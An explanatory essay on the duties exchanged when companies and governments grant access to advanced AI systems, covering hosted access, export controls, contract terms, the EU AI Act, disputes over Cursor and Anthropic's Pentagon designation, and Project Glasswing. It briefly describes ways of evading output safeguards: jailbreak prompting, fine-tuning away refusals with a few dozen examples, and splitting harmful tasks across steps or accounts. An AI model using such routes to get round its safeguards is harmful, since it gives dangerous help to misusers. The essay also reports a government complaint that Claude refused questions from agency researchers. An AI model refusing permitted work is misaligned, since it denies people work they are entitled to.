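# Reciprocal obligations attached to access to advanced AI systems

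## What is exchanged when access to an AI system carries duties

A company that develops an advanced AI system usually keeps it on computers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. It sets terms for who may use the system, for what purpose, and what they must do when something goes wrong. Governments also set terms when they license exports of the chips that run such systems or ask to test a model before its release. Some of these terms bind only the customer, while others are reciprocal obligations, in which one side accepts a duty because the other accepts one in return.

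The supplier is the developer, cloud company or export-licensing government that controls access. The recipient is the company, public body or state that gets access and takes on duties in return. The systems are mostly frontier models, meaning those among the most capable when released.

### Kinds of access

How much a supplier can ask of a recipient depends on what it still controls after access begins. Most people use these models as a hosted service, with the model running on the supplier's servers. They reach it through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The supplier can monitor requests, refuse some of them, change the rules later, and quickly close an account, either temporarily (suspension) or permanently (termination).

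Early access gives a few testers the same channel before release. They may only be able to send questions and read answers, may see some of the model's internal workings, or may inspect and retrain the whole model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standard levels along these lines. In practice, testers mostly get the most limited kind of access, and only briefly. The testing company Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The supplier can end the access afterwards, but testers still know what they learned about the model's weak points, which is one reason to ask for a confidentiality agreement.

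Some recipients need a version with fewer output safeguards, the measures that stop a system from giving harmful answers or taking harmful actions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, gives the example of verified medical researchers who must discuss a pathogen's traits for vaccine work. The supplier can still cut these users off, but until it does, it relies on their good conduct far more than on the public's, because it has removed some of the safeguards. If the work is classified, the supplier may also have to monitor them less closely.

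A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run, alter and copy the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the whole model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Meta could not end access to those copies by closing an account. Refusals that a developer has trained into a model also offer little protection once others have the weights, since the Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful training examples undid them.

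Chips let a recipient train or run models of its own choosing, and the seller usually does not see what they compute. Governments control access to chips through export controls, legal rules that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or know-how may reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have used such rules to keep certain AI chips and chip-making equipment from China. A delivered chip is about as hard to recall as a downloaded file, but it is much harder to copy, and a recipient that wants next year's chips must return to the same few suppliers.

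Export controls can also apply to hosted models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, including Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic ended up cutting off every customer. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published a commentary on the order that month, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

### Structured access, then and now

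Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named the idea of controlled access and made the main argument for it. Developers at the time were debating which research outputs to publish. Shevlane thought it mattered more how people could access a model. People can read and copy a model's file, but they can also use the model without having the file, which lets the developer allow some uses and not others. Withholding part of the file does little good. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to generate text, because its output was often offensive. Users could not generate text with the release alone, but those who found substitute code online could use the whole chatbot.

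Structured access therefore combines two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the system or building another. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, forbade others, such as spam, and judged sensitive uses case by case.

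An obvious objection is that these arrangements give developers too much power. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He also argued that free release would not spread the power, since everyone could use the model as they liked but nobody would have a say in how others used it. His point about free release seems right, but outside bodies were slow to take on the rule-making. Four years later, RUSI was still asking who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

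Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, extended the idea of structured access to outside researchers and asked how much access their work requires. Developers now sort customers into tiers. Under a programme named Daybreak, OpenAI offers versions of some models that refuse less often, for defensive security work. Individuals can apply for the Blue tier, but only organisations can apply for the Red tier, which is for more advanced work. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation must pass a business identity check, limit access to its own staff and internal security work, and, for Red, make staff log in through a single controlled system. To use the most specialised model through the API, it must by default also list the internet addresses its requests will come from. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*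 (2026) would require identity checks, logging and revocation for all of the most capable systems, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party.

Governments now test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release and has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Its mandate has centred on national security since 2025.

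### The four duties

In shared testing, a supplier and a recipient, or two governments, test a system together or exchange results. A hospital that wants an assistant for discharge letters might run it for a month on invented patients, with the developer's engineers present, and both sides would keep the list of errors. The aim is to prevent harm from a dangerous ability or a weakness that nobody notices until people depend on the system. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders with better access miss fewer of these problems and raise fewer false alarms, because they can rerun their tests.

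Whichever party operates output safeguards has a duty to keep them on, so that users don't get dangerous help. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a program that reads requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. For example, a school that runs a homework assistant keeps the filter for bomb-making instructions on, even if it occasionally blocks a legitimate chemistry question. Some users try to get past the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model to evade them. A jailbreak doesn't change the model, and its effect ends with the session, but the same method keeps working until someone fixes the weakness.

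A misuse report is a notice to the supplier or to an authority that someone has used the system for harm, or tried to. For example, a bank that catches an employee producing fake invoices with the office AI assistant tells the developer as well as the police. Although the report can't undo the fraud, it can stop the next one, whether the same person tries again through another account or a stranger tries the same method. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) covers a related problem, reports of dangerous abilities in AI models, and treats governments and AI companies as the parties best placed to respond first. At the time, nothing barred companies or researchers from voluntarily reporting to the US government, but they had little guidance on how to begin. Anyone with a duty to report needs to know at least where to send the report.

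The last duty is to repair defects, which are flaws that make harm more likely. A defect can be in the model, in its output safeguards or in software built on the model, and its location usually determines who can fix it. Suppose a travel agency's booking assistant shows one customer another customer's passport number. The agency has to fix the fault if it is in the agency's own code, but only the developer can fix it if it is in a hosted model. Repair prevents harm from known flaws, but it has side effects. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers who keep patching jailbreaks can make a model refuse legitimate medical questions. A fix to a hosted model also reaches every user at once, while a fix to downloaded weights reaches only those who install it.

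### Conditions and reciprocal obligations

A supplier that imposes any of these duties and owes nothing in return has set a condition, which may be reasonable but is not reciprocal. Daybreak largely works this way. OpenAI limits users to systems they own or have permission to test, forbids resale, and warns that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access. It has announced that it will remove one older cybersecurity model from its API on 1 February 2027. This helps users plan, but does not by itself oblige OpenAI to give the same notice next time.

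*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes sharing safety information on a principle of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) propose a looser exchange, in which outside organisations vet their own researchers, gain wider access for them, and take responsibility for any misuse tied to their access keys.

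As a rough test, an obligation is reciprocal if the supplier's failure to do its part lets the recipient claim something or frees the recipient from its own duty. An obligation that only the recipient can breach is a condition, regardless of what the contract calls it.

A recipient might ask for continued service, which matters most to those who have built their work around a model. After the June order, Ben Lipczynski of the firm Origina told SC Magazine UK that a critical tool which a foreign government can remove is "an operational risk". Even a willing supplier cannot fully guarantee service. RUSI reports that Microsoft has pledged to its European customers to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, but this does not ensure that service would continue. Notice before withdrawal is a more modest request, and a supplier can usually honour it outside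 an emergency. A recipient can also ask for warning of known defects, so that it can protect itself before they are repaired. Finally, it can ask for a say in the rules, even without a vote. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to share its decisions on access could at least run an appeals process with visible criteria and outcomes.

### Why either side would agree

A supplier has reason to give something in return for a recipient's help because it sees only part of the misuse. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a language model working as a classifier can miss a harmful task when a user splits it into harmless-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that identity checks allow a supplier to revoke access from people who attempt jailbreaks. But the supplier has to notice the attempt, and it has less evidence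 if it has agreed not to keep a customer's data. The recipient may well know who used the system, what the job required and what happened afterwards.

The recipient wants something it cannot build. Ho and colleagues note that many of the societies with most to gain from the leading AI systems may lack the money, infrastructure or training even to use them. They suggest, more speculatively, that shared access could draw states into a common set of rules. States have made this kind of bargain before, accepting inspections in return for nuclear supplies. Software defenders are in a similar position on a smaller scale, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives some of them a model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

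All this holds only while each side has something the other lacks. RUSI expects countries that lose confidence in American models to rely more on models with downloadable weights, including Chinese ones. A recipient with that option has less reason to accept inspections or reporting. A recipient with no alternative will accept almost any terms, so the supplier need not offer much. Reciprocal duties are most likely between these extremes.

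### Five questions

Arrangements that look alike on paper can work quite differently, and five questions help to tell them apart.

1. Who owes the duty, and to whom? A customer may owe its misuse reports to the developer, to a government, or to both.
2. What does each side give? Access to a hosted model for a year is worth less than a copy of the weights, and costs the supplier less control.
3. How does anyone check? For a hosted model the supplier's own logs settle a good deal. For weights or chips somebody has to go and look, or take the recipient's word.
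4. What follows a breach? Suspension frightens only a recipient that depends on the access, and a breach by the supplier may have no consequence at all.
5. Who decides that a breach has occurred, or that the rules must change? In June 2026 neither Anthropic nor its customers made that decision. The US Commerce Secretary did, by letter.

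## Contract terms for ordinary customers and for a government buyer

Most companies that use a frontier model accept its developer's standard terms without negotiating, and those terms contain some duties. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect, at the latest, when a customer first accepts them online. A separate usage policy lists the forbidden uses.

### What developers ask of ordinary customers

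Anthropic and OpenAI place much the same restrictions on customers, who may not use the models to develop weapons, write malicious software or produce sexual material involving children. Customers also may not use a model's output to train a competing model, a rule that protects the developer's business more than it protects the public.

Other rules protect the customer's own users. Under Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, a qualified professional must check advice to consumers in fields such as law and medicine before it goes out, and the customer must tell people that AI helped to produce it. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or credit, without human review. A letting agent can have the model summarise applications for a flat, but a person has to choose the tenant.

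Identity checks on ordinary customers are light: they give a name, an email address and a way to pay. OpenAI also requires an official identity document before an organisation can use some of its advanced models through the API, but it asks far more of companies in its Daybreak programme.

OpenAI gives API customers a financial reason to keep output safeguards on. In its *Service Terms*, it promises to cover them against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. A customer loses that cover if it, or anyone who uses its product, disabled or ignored the relevant filtering and safety features. This comes closer to a reciprocal obligation than anything else in the standard terms, because a customer that keeps the features on can claim something in return. But the cover applies only to infringement, so it gives a customer little extra reason to keep a filter that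 blocks, say, instructions for making a nerve agent.

The other three duties hardly appear. Ordinary customers don't have to test a model with the developer before relying on it. Customers must tell OpenAI about unauthorised use of their accounts, which covers a stolen password but not an employee who writes phishing emails from the firm's own login. Developers fix jailbreaks and bugs, but they don't promise ordinary customers a repair by any particular date.

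In return, the supplier mostly promises the service itself. OpenAI's business terms of May 2026 contain a one-line commitment to deliver the service for the agreed term, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks online contracts. The company keeps the right to change what it delivers, but under the June 2025 version of its Services Agreement, it must notify the customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, on thirty days' notice. This narrowly qualifies as a reciprocal obligation, because the customer can leave but does not get the lost function back.

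Anthropic's terms let it suspend a customer that breaks its rules. They also let it suspend a customer that has done nothing wrong if the law forbids the service, if providing it would become materially more expensive, or if one of Anthropic's own vendors cuts Anthropic off. ConductAtlas quotes the clause, which also says that Anthropic owes nothing for the customer's losses, including lost data and lost profits. A clinic that had built its appointment system on Claude would have to bear all its losses from an interruption it did nothing to cause.

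### How the duties travel down the chain

A developer rarely deals directly with everyone who uses its model. The model may pass from the developer to a cloud company, then to a firm that builds an application, and then to the application's users.

Anthropic has kept a direct contract with customers who get Claude through a cloud company or reseller. In 2024, it wrote separate terms, between itself and the customer, for people using Claude through Vertex, Google's AI platform. US federal agencies can order Claude from a reseller, Carahsoft, but Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for those orders are an agreement between Anthropic and the agency, so Anthropic can enforce its own rules even though the reseller handles the order.

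The developer's direct contract usually extends only to the company that makes the application. OpenAI's agreement lets a customer build the model into its own products and offer them to end users, who may never learn whose model they are using. Rules on use bind these end users only if the application's maker includes those rules in its own terms, through a flow-down clause. OpenAI's cover for infringement claims lapses if the maker's end users knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing, so the maker has a financial reason to watch them.

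Information has to travel the other way, from the maker to the developer, and this works less well. The maker knows its users, but the developer sees only requests made under the maker's account. If one user in fifty thousand is trying to build malware, the developer may be able to spot the requests without knowing who sent them. It can then ask the maker who sent them, or suspend the account and cut off every user. The standard terms contain no general duty to report misuse, so much depends on whether the maker chooses to answer.

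### Licences for downloadable models

With open-weight models, which anyone can download, the developer cannot even see users' requests. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models it released in April 2025, shows what terms such a developer can still set. Most people and companies may use, alter and pass on the models free of charge. A company needs Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out. Meta grants no rights in the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals who live in the European Union or companies based mainly there. Anyone who passes the models on must include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama".

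The licence also incorporates an acceptable use policy, which includes the usual bans on weapons and crime and forbids licensees to conceal known dangers of their systems from end users. In the policy, Meta asks anyone who learns of a violation, or of a bug that could lead to one, to report it. The free licence therefore comes closer to a general duty to report misuse than the paid terms do, though reporting is only a request and Meta cannot tell when someone ignores it.

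If a user breaks the licence, Meta may terminate it, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta would first have to find out about the breach, and the user's copy may have come from a stranger who removed the licence and renamed the file. Meta would then have to sue, possibly in a country whose courts are unwilling to take up the case, and show what it lost through the misuse of a product it gives away. A large company with a legal department will probably comply anyway, because it has a reputation and assets to protect. The licence does less to restrain fraudsters, who have neither and are more likely to misuse the model.

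Many developers don't try to limit how their models are used. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard free-software licence with no limits on use.

### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act fills some of these gaps. It puts duties on organisations that use an AI system in their work (deployers) and on those that develop one or put it on the market under their own name (providers). The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or act as safety components in certain products.

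Under the EU AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. If it discovers a serious incident, such as a death or a serious breach of fundamental rights, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Suppose a bank notices that its credit-scoring system has begun to reject nearly everyone from one district. Ordinary commercial terms would let the bank switch the system off without telling anyone, but the Act requires it to report the problem.

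The provider must also collect and analyse information about how its system performs after sale. If the system does not conform to the Act, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform the deployers. The Act therefore places duties related to misuse reporting and repair on both sides, while developers mostly leave these two duties out of their standard terms. The duties are not strictly reciprocal, since a bank must keep reporting even if its provider is slow to fix a problem. Each side owes its duty to the public authorities as well as to the other side.

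None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The start date for most of them was originally August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July moved it to 2 December 2027. For AI in already regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Under the Act, a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that carries. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly prohibited high-risk uses of its system. This exception gives developers a legal reason to write long lists of forbidden uses, apart from any wish to prevent harm.

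Different rules apply to a firm that retrains a general-purpose model, one that can perform many kinds of task. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a firm generally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It must then document the modification, give information to firms that build on the modified model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data it added. These duties have applied since August 2025. They will apply to hardly any ordinary customers, because adapting a frontier model to a company's own documents takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power.

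### Cursor and a supplier that wanted to leave

The AI Act does little for a customer whose supplier decides to stop supplying it. This happened in August 2026 to Cursor, a popular coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion and completed the purchase in mid-August. By then SpaceX also owned Musk's AI developer, xAI.

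On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed cut-off on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, and did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. It said Musk's companies had broken contracts before: Twitter had done so after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

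Cursor's custom contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, without showing a breach. OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract provided, about eleven weeks. During that time it would keep the existing models running but supply no new ones, so Cursor would miss Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming flagship. Losing the next release may hurt Cursor more than losing the current one, because it sells programmers a choice of the best models.

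Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reported that he also put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5 per cent. At that share, Cursor seemed able to survive losing OpenAI's models. Programmers could also connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) noted that they would pay separately and that autocomplete and background agents would not work that way. A smaller application that relied on a single developer would have had neither the low exposure nor this workaround.

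OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new cut-off date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the product Grok Build. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), Grok Build keeps OpenAI's models and gains the newer GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, and OpenAI also announced improvements to its own safeguards.

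On its face this is a better exchange than the standard terms offer, since the recipient got wider access in return for accepting tighter limits. Outsiders can't tell how tight those limits are because, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, the protections aren't public. OpenAI's reasons for changing its mind aren't public either, but the article passes on guesses from the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell it computing power. If the guesses are right, OpenAI's earlier distrust gave way to a commercial interest, and a customer with nothing to sell OpenAI should not expect the same treatment. The programmers who used Cursor had no part in either decision, but for three months they had to plan for a withdrawal that did not happen.

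### A buyer that refused the limits

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, had more power over its supplier than SpaceX did. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its products for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

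The label affects much more than the department's own contract with Anthropic. The law behind it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also lets agencies exclude a product from the work of contractors and subcontractors, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The exclusion passes down the buyer's supply chain much as a developer's usage rules pass down the seller's. A company that uses Claude to write some of its guidance software for the Pentagon has to stop doing so, even if it never objected to Anthropic's terms.

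The government's main argument is about reliability. Steptoe recounts that the government pointed to researchers at one agency whose questions Claude would not answer, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would breach its terms. If a model refuses in the middle of an operation, people may die. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, makes the argument in terms of democracy. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but not that a company should become embedded in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, complained that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development, which is the business of many of the department's suppliers. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduced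 his remarks from a CNBC interview of 20 November.

Anthropic argued that the government punished it for refusing a contract term and for publicly explaining why. It also disputed the factual findings and denied that immediate exclusion was the only reasonable option. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in an October brief, summarised in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They stressed that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination, and in their view the reasons came afterwards. They also warned that no developer can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation.

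The reliability argument is a good reason not to buy Claude for combat, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using it for other work. The department's own conduct weakens the argument further. According to the CNBC report, the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The department also kept negotiating with Anthropic for a contract after issuing the designation. Anthropic's request was unusual, though, since a truck maker does not normally tell an army where to drive its trucks. The maker of a hosted model, by contrast, keeps running and changing it, so the maker can enforce limits, and a general might worry about them.

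Two courts have reached different results, partly because they applied different statutes. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under another statute, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Lin read the statute in her case as requiring a hostile motive, which she did not find. The appeals court did not dispute that reading but held that the 2018 Act requires no such motive, so a reasonable fear that the product might fail was enough. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice. The courts conflict more directly on free speech, because the majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims.

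The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The appeals court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. This part of the court's reasoning could trouble other developers, because they all train their models and most update them. OpenAI has its own agreement with the department and says it has kept considerable control. It says it supplies its models only through the cloud, runs the safety measures at its own discretion, and has its own security-cleared staff involved in the work. The department could reuse much of its argument against Anthropic to call this control a supply chain risk.

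Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless Anthropic ultimately wins, contractors that rely on Claude for Pentagon work risk breaching their contracts.

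Meanwhile, the government has kept discussing work with Anthropic on Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and fixing security flaws in software. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the government was handling it across all its departments.

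## Access for software defenders under Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities, flaws that can let an attacker steal data or take over a machine. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Mythos could also write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. Attackers and defenders would ask such a model for much the same help, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

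On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many came from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. BT became the first British company to join, according to Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. But ENISA was apparently still negotiating its terms, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

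### What partners accepted and what they got

Anthropic's public statements contain few conditions on access. Partners were to use Mythos for defensive work, which meant finding and fixing flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. They could also attack their own systems to test them. The organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. These requirements protected outsiders as well as the partners, since a criminal who stole a partner's login could also use the model. A letter from the Office of Rep. Latta cites an April news report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

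According to the launch statement, partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". This is an expectation rather than a duty, because a partner that shares nothing can say it was unable to. Anthropic made a firmer promise to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the repairs it could disclose. It published an update on 22 May, well within that time. The update gave totals and examples but few details of what partners had found, because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

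In return, partners got the model and a share of up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

### From confidentiality to permission

The launch statement did not mention confidentiality. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that partners had signed confidentiality agreements, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that findings had stayed inside the programme and gone to Anthropic rather than to other defenders.

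Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others." The letter appears in a press release from his office, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He wrote that a large hospital with access to Mythos, for example, should be able to tell smaller hospitals that run similar software what the model had found. Those hospitals may never get access themselves, or may not be able to afford to use it.

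Anthropic replied that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset and the company had written it into their agreements. Quartz reported that partners wanted confidentiality because they did not want to expose sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became known. These are good reasons for a partner to keep its own flaws quiet for a while, but much weaker reasons to stop it from warning someone else who runs the same software.

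Under the revised terms, partners may disclose that they take part. They may also share findings, tools and code at their own discretion with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure, such as allowing time for a fix. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter, but Quartz reported that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before he sent it.

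A partner with permission to share its findings still has reasons not to. Suppose a water company finds a flaw in control software that forty other utilities use. Its lawyers may worry about admitting that its own system is exposed, its engineers are busy, and a warning would benefit the other utilities. Staying silent would break no rule, and the other utilities would probably never learn that the company knew. A duty to share would let somebody demand the warning and object if it did not come. It would also help an engineer who wants to send the warning, because she could tell the lawyers that the company has to.

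If partners had to share their findings with everyone at once, attackers would learn of them too, and a company might scan less software if every discovery brought paperwork. A narrower duty to tell the software's maintainer or a federal vulnerability clearinghouse within a fixed number of days would avoid most of these problems. Gottheimer asked only that partners be free to share, which they now are.

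Some participants have used their freedom to share what they learn. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, published an account of its work with Mythos and invited other teams to compare notes. Quartz reported that American banks with access have passed findings to smaller banks without it.

### How many flaws, and how many repairs

In its update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. It gave no total for how many of these the partners had confirmed or repaired, but said that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

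Much more detail is available on a separate project, Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. By May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. About one in eleven of these reports was a false alarm, and more than a quarter were real but less serious than the model had rated them. This is a good record for an automated tool, but the model's raw totals overstate the danger by a fair amount.

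Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard showing what happened to the open-source findings. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied its May figures to an open-source security mailing list, so they can be compared with the November figures. Both sets cover flaws of every severity, and the November set includes flaws found by other Claude models.

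| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases the fix, but a patch protects only the people who install it.

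In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most maintainers were still within the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people making the fixes were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the 1,596 flaws in the May count, whose 90 days ran out by late August. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for those flaws, about three in five of the flaws still had no known patch. Unannounced fixes may account for some of these, but overload is probably the main reason.

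Maintainers become overloaded because Mythos can search code day and night, but a person has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. High and critical flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were already receiving a flood of poor bug reports written by other people's AI tools, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

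The checking also delays reports. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that route. Anthropic attributes much of the backlog to limited capacity. It sent another 3,225 reports directly, without the same outside check, and acknowledges that some may be false alarms. This saved Anthropic time but left part of the checking to maintainers, only some of whom had asked for unchecked reports.

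Attackers need only one unpatched flaw. In a joint report, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP warned that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to outpace repairs, according to CyberScoop.

### Who owes the repair

Many of the flaws that Mythos finds are in software that neither Anthropic nor its partners wrote. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it and has a reason to. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model less capable than Mythos. Anthropic says this was possible because they were mostly fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

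Suppose a volunteer maintains a small software library that reads image files, a bank uses it in its app, and Anthropic finds a flaw in the library. The volunteer knows the code best, but open-source licences normally supply software "as is", so she owes the bank nothing. The bank has money and customers to protect and can repair its own copy, but that does not help the library's other users. Anthropic does not control the library, but its report sets a deadline for public disclosure that the volunteer did not ask for.

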